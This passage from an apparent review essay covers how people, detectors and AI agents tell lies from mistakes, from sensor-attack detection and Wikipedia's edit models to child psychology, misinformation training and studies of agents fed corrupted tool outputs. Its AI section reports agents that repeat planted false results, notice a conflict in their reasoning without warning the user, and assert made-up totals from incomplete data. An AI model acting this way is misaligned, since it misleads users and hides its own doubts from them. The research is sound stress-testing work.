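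Park and colleagues instead gave each sensor a margin of error and a number of readings that could fall outside it. They set these by driving the vehicle at a constant speed over grass, asphalt and snow for four minutes. In any 50 consecutive readings (five seconds), the GPS was allowed 9 that were off by more than 0.19 metres per second, and the left encoder 11 that were off by more than 0.195 metres per second. If the two sensors differ by more than their combined margins, at least one of them must be outside its margin. If this happens more than 20 times in 50 readings, at least one sensor has exceeded its allowance, and the detector raises an alarm. To identify the compromised sensor, the detector needs an upper limit on how many sensors are under attack. Any sensor that clashes in this way with more sensors than that limit must be compromised.

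They tested the method on recordings of 17 drives, to which they added artificial attacks on one sensor at a time. The table gives the share of tests that raised an alarm:

| Detector | No attack | Constant 0.8 m/s added | Random 0 to 0.8 m/s added | Stealthy attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.06% | 62.7% | 4.9% | 0% |
| Window of 10 readings | 0.64% | 99.7% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Window of 50 readings | 0% | 100% | 93.3% | 0% |
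| Window of 200 readings | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Against the crude attacks, longer windows raised the detection rate and eliminated false alarms, though alarms came slightly later. The stealthy attacker knows the other sensors' readings and chooses a false one that makes the combined estimate as uncertain as possible. The detector almost never caught this attack. Even the 0.5% detection rate with the shortest window was below the false alarm rate for that window.

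The method separates lasting errors from passing ones. Park and colleagues count a permanently broken sensor as attacked, and they leave attacks that stay within the allowance to future work. This may be enough for a vehicle, which should ignore a sensor whether it is broken or hijacked. A company that finds a false account number has more reason to distinguish a mistake from an attack, because it would correct a clerk's mistake but report fraud to the police.

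### Damage and good faith on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers make this distinction when they check new edits. Halfaker and Geiger (2019), who describe the encyclopedia's machine-learning service ORES, report that these volunteers wanted to respond very differently to vandals and to newcomers who had broken a rule by accident. The ORES team therefore asked volunteers to label whether each past edit did damage and, separately, whether its author meant well. The labelling tool hid who had made the edit, to reduce prejudice against certain kinds of editor. The team then trained one model on each question.

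In a test on 19,445 edits to the English Wikipedia, the damage model flagged 412 of the 743 damaging edits and 713 of the 18,702 harmless ones. If an unflagged edit counts as accepted, the model's sensitivity is moderate (d′ of about 1.9) and it is biased toward accepting edits (c of about −0.8). Patrollers can lower the threshold to catch three quarters of the damage while reading only 12% of all edits, though roughly four in five of the edits they read will be harmless.

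Accuracy figures for the good-faith model need more careful interpretation. *Help:New filters for edit review/Quality and Intent Filters*, a guide for Wikipedia's editors, puts the accuracy of the filter for well-meant edits at about 99%. It also reports that one in 20 edits to English Wikipedia has problems and that only about half of those are deliberate vandalism. So around 97.5% of edits are free of vandalism, and a filter that labelled every edit well-meant would be nearly as accurate.

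A better test is whether the two scores together can pick out harmful edits by people who meant well. Halfak (2017), in *Lack of intersection between damaging & goodfaith for English Wikipedia*, investigated why a search for edits that were both "likely" damaging and "very likely" in good faith found none. Looser thresholds produced some, and 19 of the 30 that Halfak checked by hand were damaging in some way. With so small a sample, the true share could be anywhere from 44% to 80%.

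The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, has since stopped developing both models in favour of a single score, Revert Risk, which estimates how likely it is that other editors will undo an edit. Wikimedia's *ORES* page explains that the two old scores had a very strong inverse correlation, so people tended to treat good faith as the opposite of damage. The new model also learns from past reverts, which exist in every language, so volunteers don't need to label edits by hand. But editors revert clumsy edits as well as malicious ones, so the reverts it learns from give little information about intent.

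The weak separation is not very surprising, because each model scores one edit at a time, and a single edit often contains little evidence of its author's motives. A long series of reports from the same source could contain more.

### Hiding among honest mistakes

The economics paper *A Theory of Credibility* (Joel Sobel, 1985) models a series of decisions in which the listener relies on an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy. The adviser always knows the truth, and after each decision the listener finds out whether the advice was correct. An enemy starts by giving good advice, because a lie gains more once the listener trusts the adviser. A friend in this model is never wrong, so the first lie exposes the enemy and ends its influence. The enemy lies when the stakes are high enough to justify that loss.

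Benabou and Laroque extend Sobel's model to advisers who are sometimes honestly mistaken, so a manipulator's lies can pass for mistakes. Suppose an honest source is right in 90% of its reports. A manipulator has equally good information but reports the opposite of what it believes one time in ten. It is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, because a lie about a mistaken belief is true). A false report is then only 1.8 times as likely from the manipulator as from the honest source. A listener who starts with a 10% suspicion should raise it to about 17% after one false report and lower it after each correct one.

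If the manipulator keeps this up, the listener will eventually find out. By Bayes' rule, roughly 175 reports are needed on average to raise the listener's suspicion from 10% to 95%. If honest sources were right 99% of the time and the manipulator still lied one time in ten, it would take about 30. Reducing honest errors therefore also makes liars easier to detect, because their lies are harder to mistake for honest errors.

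Those figures are based on three assumptions: the listener later learns which reports were false, the source can't come back under a new name, and the manipulator doesn't adapt. When the listener grows suspicious, the manipulator's lies have less effect, so it has reason to tell the truth for a while and let its reputation recover.

A manipulator that knows more than the listener assumes can go undetected by this count. If it is never mistaken but lies in 10 of 100 reports, its record matches that of an honest source that is right 90% of the time. The listener can still check which reports are wrong. Suppose the source stood to gain from 10 of the 100 reports. An honest source would get one of those 10 wrong on average, and the chance that five or more of its ten errors would be among them is about 1 in 1,500.

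This test works only if the listener knows which reports the source could profit from and the source has lied several times. A fraudster who needs only one large payment to go through can tell the truth in every earlier report, leaving no error to find until the money is gone.

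## How do people tell a liar from someone who is mistaken?

A source's record is no help against a fraudster who has told the truth until now. People have the same problem when a dealer recommends a car or a stranger gives directions. They can also consider whether the speaker is in a position to know, what the speaker stands to gain, and whether the statement fits what they already believe. Psychologists disagree about how well people do this and whether training makes them better at it or only more suspicious.

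### Checking the source and the content

In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) define the term as people's capacity to judge both the source and the content of what others tell them, so as to avoid false beliefs. They argue that this capacity evolved together with communication. Other people are mistaken no more often than we are, and they know things that we don't, so if everyone were honest, we might well benefit from believing them without checking. But a speaker gains by saying whatever has the desired effect on the listener, true or not. Without protection against this, many listeners would be worse off for listening, and communication could hardly have lasted. At most, this argument shows that people are vigilant enough to benefit from listening on average, and they could still be poor at catching any particular lie.

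A source's competence and benevolence can both change with the topic and the occasion. In one of Sperber and colleagues' examples, you can generally trust Joan about Japanese prints, but less so when she is selling one. Such fine distinctions take effort, so people often rely on a general impression. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, participants' ratings of how trustworthy faces looked after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. People evidently form these impressions fast, but the experiment doesn't show that they are right.

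Vigilance toward content means comparing a statement with what one already knows. A valid proof is convincing even if it comes from a known liar, and nobody believes a person who says "I am mute". Most statements are less clear-cut. Sperber and colleagues suggest that listeners already have to recall some related beliefs to understand a statement, so checking it against those beliefs takes little extra effort. If the two conflict, the outcome depends on how much the listener trusts each. When a drunk in the street reports a white elephant around the corner, the listener dismisses the report. When a man who looks about 22 says he is 29, the listener believes him and revises the guess. It is harder when a trusted source contradicts a firm belief. If you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy, whom you trust, tells you that he is only 22, you have to give up some of your trust in Lucy or your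 belief about Gil's job, because hardly anyone qualifies that young.

Lucy's listener knows something is wrong but not what, like the agent with two account numbers for one supplier. Checking for coherence also misses any lie that fits what the listener believes, much as the checksum missed the fraudster's genuine account.

Sperber and colleagues describe vigilance as "the opposite of blind trust" and distinguish it from distrust. They compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also watch where everyone is going, mostly without noticing, and pay more attention when someone staggers or looks aggressive. In signal detection theory, a vigilant listener would have high sensitivity, while a distrustful one would merely have a high threshold for accepting anything.

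### What children can do, and when

Children use a speaker's track record before they can handle lies. In *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (2005), Koenig and Harris ran three experiments with 119 three- and four-year-olds. In the first, one speaker named familiar objects correctly and another named them wrongly. The two then gave different names for an object the children had never seen. The four-year-olds preferred the name the accurate speaker gave, but the three-year-olds did not. When the second speaker instead admitted not knowing the familiar objects' names, both age groups preferred the other speaker.

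Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues (2007), in *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants*, suspected that three-year-olds had trouble remembering which speaker was which. They kept the speakers in fixed seats, referred to each by the colour of her shirt and had each name four familiar objects instead of three. They also varied how many errors each speaker made:

| Share of familiar objects each speaker named correctly | Three-year-olds | Four-year-olds |
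|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | Preferred the better speaker | Preferred the better speaker |
| 100% and 25% | Preferred the better speaker | Preferred the better speaker |
| 75% and 0% | No reliable preference | Preferred the better speaker |
| 75% and 25% | No reliable preference | Preferred the better speaker |

The three-year-olds chose the more accurate speaker only if that speaker had made no mistakes. Pasquini and colleagues conclude that children of this age mistrust anyone who makes a single mistake, and so mistrust two speakers equally if both have been wrong. They conclude that four-year-olds instead compare how often each speaker is wrong. The groups were small (the first experiment had 21 three-year-olds and 20 four-year-olds), so the younger children may have had a weak preference that the test missed.

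These experiments show less about how children explain an error. An adult who calls a brush a plate could be ignorant, joking or lying, and a child can avoid that adult without deciding which. Pasquini and colleagues also gave the children a standard test of whether they understand that people can have false beliefs. They showed each child a crayon box with candles in it and asked, among other things, what a friend who hadn't looked inside would expect to find. Most three-year-olds said candles. As a group, they could tell a perfect speaker from a bad one even though they couldn't pass this test.

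In *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, Mascaro and Sperber (2009) tested when children understand deception by telling them directly about a speaker's character or intentions. Three-year-olds already preferred a kind speaker's claims to a mean speaker's, but children did not understand that a statement from someone described as a liar was false until they were four. At around four, they also began to recognise lies from someone who meant to deceive them, and they kept improving at this until about six.

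Vanderbilt and colleagues (2011) found that children start treating deceivers differently from helpers at a later age when they have to work out the speaker's intentions for themselves. According to *Would a robot trust you?*, 90 children aged three, four and five watched a video of one adult advising another on which of two boxes held a sticker. A "helper" pointed to the right box and a "tricker" to the wrong one. The same person then advised the child. Only the five-year-olds treated helpers and trickers differently.

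Young children can keep trusting someone who repeatedly misleads them. *Gullible's travel* (Mascaro and Morin, 2014) describes an experiment by Couillard and Woodward in which children guessed which of two bowls held a sticker. A rival, who would keep the sticker if the child guessed wrong, pointed to the empty bowl every time. The researchers had warned the children that this person was "tricky", and the children saw where the sticker was after each round. After ten rounds, the youngest had still not learned to choose the other bowl.

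Three-year-olds can prefer a kind speaker to a mean one, but they can't resist a lone liar. Mascaro and Morin point out that with two speakers, a child only has to decide which is better, while with one, the child has to treat what the speaker conveys as false and infer that the opposite is true. Three-year-olds also have this difficulty with honest speakers who are mistaken and with stale data. When the facts change and a sign no longer matches them, they tend to insist that the sign is still correct. So at this age the problem seems to be with false information in general, not just lies.

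Young children probably fall for deception because they find it hard to doubt a familiar gesture such as pointing, not because they lack self-control. In Mascaro and Sperber (2019), *The pragmatic role of trust in young children's interpretation of unfamiliar signals*, a hostile informant always marked the empty box, but with a marker or an arrow that the children didn't recognize as communication. Three- and four-year-olds learned to avoid the marked box, so they can evidently choose the box that an informant does not indicate. Mascaro, Morin and Sperber (2016) likewise attribute preschoolers' blindness to deception to a trusting attitude that comes with communication. In their three studies, with 125 children, three-year-olds could hide information and even tell lies in simple settings.

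Unlike the tasks above, an experiment by Mills and Keil (2005), summarised in The Psychologist, asked children to explain false statements. Six-year-olds, like adults, were more likely to call a false claim a lie if it served the speaker's interests, and a mistake if it went against them. This is the same kind of evidence as whether a source's errors benefit the source, and it is no more conclusive. Participants could also choose a third explanation, that the speaker's wishes had biased an honest judgement, but only the 12-year-olds chose it often.

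People can therefore judge a speaker's knowledge and intent separately, as Shafto and colleagues' model assumes, but this ability develops over several years. At three or four, children prefer kind speakers and have a rough sense of who gets things right. They learn later to explain a particular falsehood by the speaker's motive, and later still to allow for honest bias.

### Are adults wary or gullible?

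Hugo Mercier, who co-wrote the 2010 paper with Sperber, argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that adults are more wary than gullible. He says that propaganda and advertising change far fewer minds than most people suppose, and that people are more likely to reject good information than to accept bad information.

Research on lie detection seems to contradict this. Bond and DePaulo (2006) combined experiments in which about 24,000 people judged whether others were lying, without special training or equipment. On average they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They believed 61% of the true statements and 53% of the lies. Those rates give a d′ of about 0.2 and a c of about −0.18, so people could barely tell lies from truths and leaned slightly toward belief.

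The philosopher Kourken Michaelian (2010) concluded from such findings that if testimony is mostly reliable, it is because speakers are mostly honest, not because listeners filter out lies. The communication researcher Timothy Levine takes a similar view in his truth-default theory. He argues that people assume others are honest, usually without considering the alternative, until something makes them suspicious, such as an obvious motive to lie or a conflict with known facts.

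Believing by default is sensible if lies are rare. Mascaro and Morin cite surveys in which American adults reported telling fewer than two lies a day. If 19 in 20 statements are honest, a listener who believes everything is right 95% of the time. A listener who judges each statement by the speaker's manner, with the success rates Bond and DePaulo found, is right only about 60% of the time, mostly because they disbelieve 39% of the honest statements. But this calculation counts every error equally, and the listener who believes everything could still lose more if a few lies concern large sums of money.

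Sperber and colleagues accept that people are bad at spotting lies from behaviour, even with training and even when the liars are three years old. But in their theory of vigilance, people rely mostly on what they know about the speaker, whether the statement checks out and what the speaker has to gain, rather than on signs like a nervous face. The judge in a typical lie-detection experiment has none of this evidence, so the 54% figure is only weak evidence against the theory. It does rule out the popular idea that a liar's manner reliably reveals the lie.

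Mercier's evidence has the opposite limitation. It comes from everyday life, where people can compare propaganda with their own beliefs and other sources. Their resistance shows that they don't believe everything they hear, but not that they can tell good information from bad, because someone who ignores all political messages also resists the false ones. Testing that ability requires measuring how people respond to true messages as well.

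Researchers also disagree about whether people first believe a statement and only afterwards doubt it. Sperber and colleagues review experiments by Daniel Gilbert, who had people read invented facts about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". Participants who were distracted while reading that word tended later to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people automatically accept a statement in the course of understanding it. But the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When Hasson and colleagues (2005) repeated the procedure with statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared.

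Sperber and colleagues also ask how people who trust by default would notice reasons for suspicion unless they were already vigilant. This is a fair question for truth-default theory, but the answer may bring the two views closer together. Levine's listener must somehow register motives and contradictions, and the pedestrian in the crowded street is barely aware of watching anyone. Both descriptions fit a person who accepts most statements with little thought but reacts to certain warning signs.

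A more substantial disagreement is about why most speakers are honest. Michaelian thinks listeners need little vigilance because most speakers are honest. Sperber and colleagues think speakers are honest partly because listeners are vigilant, since people who expect to be caught have less to gain from lying. If this is right, listeners who stopped checking would soon hear more lies. Laboratory tests of lie detection can't settle the question, because the experimenter decides how many of the speakers lie.

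### What training in suspicion costs

If people already lean toward rejecting good information, teaching them to be suspicious could do harm. The best-known training of this kind is "inoculation", which exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation in the hope that they will resist stronger doses later. In *Bad News*, a browser game that takes about 15 minutes, the player produces fake news and gathers followers with six techniques, including emotional language, conspiracy theories and impersonation. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19. To test the games, researchers asked players to rate true and false news items before and after playing. They reported that players got better at spotting misinformation, but in some cases they analysed only the false items.

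In *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) reanalysed five papers on these games with the true items included. The data came from 17,387 people, 13,564 of them in a single study. They measured discrimination by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement. They measured bias separately, on a scale where higher values mean more scepticism.

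Across the studies, the average changes were as follows, in standard deviations (Cohen's d, which is not the same as d′):

| Group | Discrimination | Bias toward scepticism |
|---|---|---|
| Played one of the games (8 comparisons) | +0.17 | +0.57 |
| Played *Tetris* or nothing (5 comparisons) | +0.09 | +0.16 |
| Difference | 0.08 (p = 0.61) | 0.41 (p = 0.01) |

The games made people more sceptical but did not clearly improve their discrimination, or ability to tell true items from false ones, compared with the control groups. In one of the papers, 96 people played *Bad News* and 102 played *Tetris*. Discrimination rose from 0.73 to 0.75 with *Bad News* and from 0.70 to 0.71 with *Tetris*, while the *Bad News* players became more doubtful of both true and false items. This added scepticism may not last, since in another experiment, with 54 players, it had faded nine weeks later.

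The title of the reanalysis is more definite than its results. Judging by the p-value, the games' real advantage in discrimination could be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations, a range that includes a useful improvement. The bias score can also rise without people believing true news any less. If a judge still accepts 95% of true items but accepts 20% of false ones instead of 50%, discrimination (d′) rises from 1.65 to 2.49, and bias (c) rises from −0.82 to −0.40 because the judge accepts fewer items overall. In several of the studies, though, ratings of true news did fall.

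Before any training, participants' average AUC ranged from 0.70 to 0.89 across the groups, while Bond and DePaulo's results correspond to an AUC of only about 0.56. Part of the difference is probably because the researchers wrote many of the false headlines to illustrate a particular trick, which made them easy to recognise. But readers can also compare a headline with what they know about the world, as Sperber and colleagues' theory predicts, and they can seldom do that with a stranger's story in a laboratory.

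Other measures against misinformation can also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. Their participants were 2,008 people in the United States, 2,147 in Poland and 1,972 in Hong Kong. Each saw one of six kinds of social media post, or none in the control group, and then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims. Three kinds used existing approaches, such as tips for spotting fake news, and three used new versions meant to do less damage to trust, such as tips for spotting political bias. Almost all six reduced belief in false claims, but most, including the new versions, also reduced belief in true ones. The effects were clearest in the United States and Poland. In Hong Kong they were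 mostly in the same direction but too weak to distinguish from chance.

How much this matters depends on how common false news is. Suppose 95% of the news people read is true, and a warning stops them from believing 10% of the false items and 1% of the true ones. Out of 2,000 items, 100 are false and 1,900 are true, so the warning prevents 10 false beliefs and 19 true ones. The warning could still be worthwhile if the false beliefs would have done much more harm than losing the true ones, but a test with equal numbers of true and false items would make it look far better than it is.

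### Why the studies disagree

Inoculation researchers have replied with a larger analysis by Simchon and colleagues, which pooled 33 experiments and found better discrimination and no general rise in scepticism. The analysis's larger size could explain why it detected an improvement in discrimination that the smaller reanalysis missed, but it doesn't so easily explain why the shift toward scepticism disappeared.

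In *Helping people spot misinformation*, the psychologist Tom Stafford says the new analysis improved his opinion of inoculation. His main reservation is that all 33 experiments come from the same extended research group, so they may share a flaw that combining them wouldn't remove. Web pages that agree because one person wrote them all pose the same problem. Stafford also counts Hoes and colleagues' results as independent evidence against inoculation, but their experiments tested brief messages rather than inoculation games, and compared average ratings instead of using signal detection theory. Their finding that people came to doubt true claims could hold for fact-checks and tips even if practice with a game does improve judgement.

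The choice of news items could account for some of the remaining disagreement. The study with 13,564 players was one of the few in which Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found better discrimination after a game, with AUC rising from 0.88 to 0.91. Its two true items were that President Trump wanted a wall on the Mexican border and that Britain would leave the European Union. Before the game, players rated the reliability of these items at an average of 6.1 out of 7. Players were very unlikely to doubt such well-known facts, so a general increase in suspicion would have affected only the false items and looked like better judgement. The study also had no control group. When the true items were as obscure as the false ones, *Bad News* produced no clear improvement.

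Stafford also raises the possibility that the false items in all these experiments have clear but unrealistic signs of being false. Players who have learned to notice emotional language and conspiracy theories may really be better at rejecting headlines that contain them. That would count as better discrimination in the experiment, but it would be little help with a false report written in sober prose, and it could make players doubt a true report written in emotional language.

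One experiment could test these explanations together. An independent laboratory could give trained and untrained people true and false items that are equally unfamiliar, only some of which use the techniques from the game. If training helps people tell true from false only in the items that use those techniques, they have learned to recognise a style. If it also helps them spot plainly written falsehoods, without reducing their belief in equally obscure true items, the case for inoculation would be much stronger.

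## How readily do AI agents accept wrong tool outputs?

Researchers test how well an agent judges its tools by changing what a tool returns and checking whether the error reaches the agent's final answer. The first tests of this kind used single questions. In *Tools Fail*, Sun, Min and colleagues (2024) gave models a broken calculator's output and found that the models tended to copy it, though a short disclaimer helped most of them. ClashEval, a benchmark from the same year, measured how often a false passage made a model give up an answer it already had right. An agent has more chances to catch an error than a model in these tests because it can search again or try another tool.

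### Three corrupted tools

The largest of the newer tests is the one by Yang and colleagues that planted a former German chancellor in search results. It covers 14 models and three tools:

- **Web search.** Agents answered 418 factual questions and could search as often as they liked. A language model rewrote the results so that they all supported one wrong answer, and the researchers dropped any result that still contained the right one.
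- **A sub-agent**, meaning a second language model that reads a document and reports back. Agents asked it to summarise research papers and novels, and its summaries contained one false claim.
- **A code executor**, which runs short programs. Agents used it for 300 arithmetic problems. The researchers multiplied or divided every number in its output by a fixed factor and reversed the sign in half of the problems.

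The adoption rate is the share of cases in which an agent that received the corrupted content repeated it in its final answer. The override rate is the adoption rate on questions that the model gets right without the tool, in at least two of three attempts. The averages over the 14 models were:

| Tool and error | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible wrong answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
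| Search: invented name or absurd number | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: answer to a different question | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced by a false one | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code executor: wrong by a factor of up to 2 | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code executor: wrong by a factor of 2 to 101 | 24.5% | 22.7% |

Agents are more likely to reject errors that are easy to see. For example, they seldom accepted "11" as the name of a chancellor. With the smaller arithmetic errors, they adopted 56.3% of results with the right sign but 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 13.0% of wrong sums and 57.1% of wrong logarithms, presumably because a sum is easier to check.

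A model that can solve a problem won't necessarily notice a wrong solution to it. Muse-Glimmer-30B and GPT-5.4-nano each solved about 93% of the arithmetic problems unaided. When the code executor's output contained the smaller errors, Muse-Glimmer-30B adopted 4.9% of the wrong results and GPT-5.4-nano adopted 60.4%.

Most of the 14 models are small or medium-sized, so Yang and colleagues also ran 90 of the search questions on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6. These models adopted 48.9% to 59.3% of the plausible wrong answers, and their override rates were 33.3% to 40.0%. Each model had only one attempt per question, so the override rates are imprecise (Sonnet 5's could be from 14% to 55%). The developers have since released newer models, which may do better.

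Agents were no more careful on harder tasks. When they had to rely on a sub-agent's report to answer multiple-choice questions about a long text, they adopted the report's false claim 94.7% of the time. In tasks that combined a retrieval tool with the code executor, accuracy fell from over 98% when the outputs were correct to between 20% and 26% when both tools were wrong.

Naturally occurring tool errors may do less damage than planted ones. In *ToolGate* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions about images, a wrong tool output turned a correct answer into a wrong one in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%).

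### When trusting the tool makes sense

A high adoption rate is not always a sign of bad judgement. The six models on which Yang and colleagues tested remedies answered an average of 53% of the search questions correctly from memory and 94% with correct search results. Even if a trusting agent gets every question wrong when its search results are corrupted, it still does better than an agent that never searches, unless more than 44% of its searches are corrupted. For the code executor, the same models scored 86% unaided and 99.8% with correct outputs, so the break-even point is about 14%.

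The override rate is a stricter test, but it depends on knowing which of the agent's own answers are right, and the agent doesn't know that. Some deference to tool outputs is sensible when the facts may have changed since training. Adoption was higher for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). Many of the planted answers had once been true, so the test partly measures how agents handle stale data, which is a separate problem. But even on facts that never change, the override rate was 53.9%. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several answered "Albert II" after reading corrupted results.

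Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, work out how much weight a tool should get. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer before using the tool, q the probability it would give if it went entirely by what the tool led it to believe, and λ the weight of the tool, from 0 to 1. The model's final probability r then satisfies

logit(r) = (1 − λ) logit(p) + λ logit(q)

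where logit(p) is ln[p/(1 − p)], the logarithm of the odds. If p is 0.95 and q is 0.2, a weight of 0.5 lowers the probability of the correct answer to 0.69, and a weight of 0.8 lowers it to 0.37. Zhao and colleagues prove that when logit(p) is at least as high as the average logit(q) to expect from the tool, the best weight is zero. An agent can't apply this rule directly, since it would have to know which answer is correct, but the rule does predict where tools should do harm.

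The researchers tested the prediction on Qwen3-Coder-30B. Where the model's prior belief in the right answer was stronger than the estimated support from the tool, using the tool turned a right answer into a wrong one 15.2% of the time. On the other questions, the rate was 0.5%. Part of the gap is inevitable, because only answers that start out right can become wrong. But when the researchers shuffled the changes in belief among the questions, the first group's rate was only 6% to 10%.

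Whether models accept a wrong tool output also depends on how it is presented. Zhao and colleagues took misleading clues that had led models astray and gave them to the models again, presented in different ways. Presented as a tool result, a clue overturned a confident right answer 49.8% of the time on average. With an added note that limited the clue's authority, the rate fell to 19.1%. All the clues were misleading, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a note would also make models ignore good ones.

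Yang and colleagues found an even larger gap with arithmetic. Six models adopted 40.2% of wrong results that came from the code executor, but only 1.8% of the same results when the user stated them. The instructions may account for some of the gap, since the code executor prompt told agents to use the tool to solve the problem.

### Doubts that don't reach the user

Agents that repeated corrupted content from search or the code executor warned the user in only 4.2% of their final answers. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote about two thirds of those warnings, and the rate for the other models was 1.5%.

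The agents had often noticed a problem before they gave a wrong answer. Nearly all of them called the code executor more often when its outputs were wrong. Yang and colleagues could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models, which gives more direct evidence. Qwen3-30B-Think gave a corrupted number as its answer in 355 runs. Its final reasoning mentioned a conflict in 312 of those runs and contained the correct value in 259, but none of the 355 answers warned the user. The larger Qwen3-235B-Think gave a corrupted number in 173 runs. Its reasoning contained the correct value in 111 of them, and it warned the user in 12.

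The label "conflict" is broad here and also covers remarks about rounding and formatting. For GPT and Gemini models, only summaries of the reasoning are available. The correct value appears less often in these summaries, either because the models had fewer doubts or because the summaries leave those doubts out.

The code executor applied the same factor every time, so rerunning a program seemed to confirm the wrong result, as did looking up a supplier in the same portal again. A test with a known answer would have exposed the fault at once. For example, a program that prints the number 1 would have returned the factor itself.

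### One wrong output or a whole series

Other experiments seem to show that agents recover from most errors. *When Tool Outputs Go Wrong*, a 2026 study from the machine-learning conference ICML, started with runs in which agents had correctly answered questions that require several facts. The researchers replaced one tool output that the answer depended on, then let the agent continue with unaltered tool outputs. They did this 3,175 times across three models and six kinds of alteration. In 87.5% of the runs they judged, the agent still reached the right answer. GPT-4.1 recovered in 94% to 98% of cases, depending on the alteration, and Llama-3.3-70B in 71% to 78%.

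The studies differ mainly in whether a later tool call could give the agent the right answer. In the ICML study, the next call could do so, but in the experiments by Yang and colleagues, every later search or calculation repeated the error.

In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tested both situations with the same model, questions, prompt and tools, varying only what the agent's searches returned. The scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B on 300 questions. F1 measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer, from 0 to 100.

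| What the searches returned | F1 |
|---|---|
| Faithful evidence | 44.8 |
| A misleading page first, then faithful evidence | 39.1 |
| No evidence | 22.3 |
| Misleading pages on a related topic every time | 9.5 |
| Paragraphs from the wrong pages every time | 4.7 |

The agent's score fell by less than 6 points when it saw a misleading page from the same pool once, and by 35 points when such pages kept coming. Agents can therefore often accept wrong outputs and still often recover. They tend to settle on whatever most of their evidence supports, and they do well if later outputs are accurate.

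This kind of recovery requires little judgement, because an agent that believed every output equally could also recover, as long as correct outputs eventually outnumbered the wrong one. In the ICML study, 54.8% of the judged runs reached the right answer without the agent acknowledging that the earlier evidence was wrong. Agents often noticed when evidence was missing or obviously irrelevant, but usually did not notice wrong evidence written in fluent prose. The recovery rate may also be inflated, because the study used only runs in which the agent had already succeeded once.

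A network glitch may be gone by the next call, but a stale record, a systematic bug or a fraudster's account number will still be there. The high recovery rates are therefore reassuring mainly about glitches.

The run without evidence shows the agent's fallback, which is what it would do or answer if it rejected the tool output. Zhang and colleagues argue that every test of tool use should include this run, because it shows whether bad evidence only reduces a tool's benefit or makes it worse than having no tool. For Qwen2.5-7B, faithful evidence added 22.5 points to the fallback score, and paragraphs from the wrong pages subtracted 17.6. Searching would therefore help on average unless it misled the agent on more than 56% of questions. GPT-4o could answer more from memory, so it had less to gain from searching and more to lose. It scored 65.8 with faithful evidence, 52.7 with none and 2.8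 with wrong paragraphs, so its threshold was only 21%.

These scores reflect more than how readily the models believed wrong text. When given wrong paragraphs, GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its 8 permitted steps, which suggests that it often kept searching until it ran out of steps. The models (Qwen2.5, Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o) date from 2024, so the exact numbers are a poor guide to current agents.

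### Errors without an error message

Agents are much better at noticing a tool failure when the tool returns an explicit error than when it returns a plausible wrong value. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) introduced a single fault into each of more than a thousand runs by six models, after which the tools worked normally. Agents treated the output as a problem in 91.3% of cases with an explicit error and 58.8% of cases with a plausible wrong value. They also did so in 26.8% of runs without a fault. If treating an output as a problem counts as rejecting it, d′ is about 2.0 for explicit errors and 0.8 for wrong values.

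After a wrong value, the agent left its simulated environment in the same state as a fault-free run 60.4% of the time, while two fault-free runs matched each other 63.3% of the time. The wrong values seemed to do little harm by this measure, but it only covers changes to the environment, such as booking a flight or moving a file. An agent that reads a wrong balance and reports it to the user changes nothing in the environment, so it counts as having recovered.

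In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) checked the answers four agents gave when their tools failed. When a tool refused access to a file, the agents reported failure or gave no result 78.1% of the time and asserted a wrong or unsupported answer 15.3% of the time. When a tool returned incomplete but plausible data, they asserted a wrong answer 38.3% of the time. One agent received half the rows of a sales table and reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750.

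The agents seldom retried a faulty call, repeating it at most once in 91% of runs with incomplete or garbled data. Reasoning before acting helped somewhat. When the researchers removed that step, wrong answers on incomplete data rose from 38% to 52%.

An instruction never to make up a value reduced wrong answers when the tool reported an error, but not when the data was incomplete (38% without the instruction and 40% with it). An agent that doesn't detect the missing rows has no sign that its answer is made up. Automated checks of the answer against the tool outputs also miss the error, because $32,000 is the sum of the rows that the agent received. A monitoring system built around such checks lowered the rate of wrong answers on incomplete data only from 38.3% to 32.1%.

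### Prompts and labels

A remedy should make the agent adopt fewer corrupted outputs without making it worse at using correct ones. Yang and colleagues measured both effects for three added instructions. COMPARE told the agent to compare the tool output with what it already knew. VERIFY told it to make one different check for counterevidence if the output conflicted with what it knew. DISCLOSE told it to report conflicting claims to the user and explain which one it used. The table gives averages over six models, with accuracy on correct outputs first and adoption of corrupted outputs second.

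| Tool | No instruction | COMPARE | VERIFY | DISCLOSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
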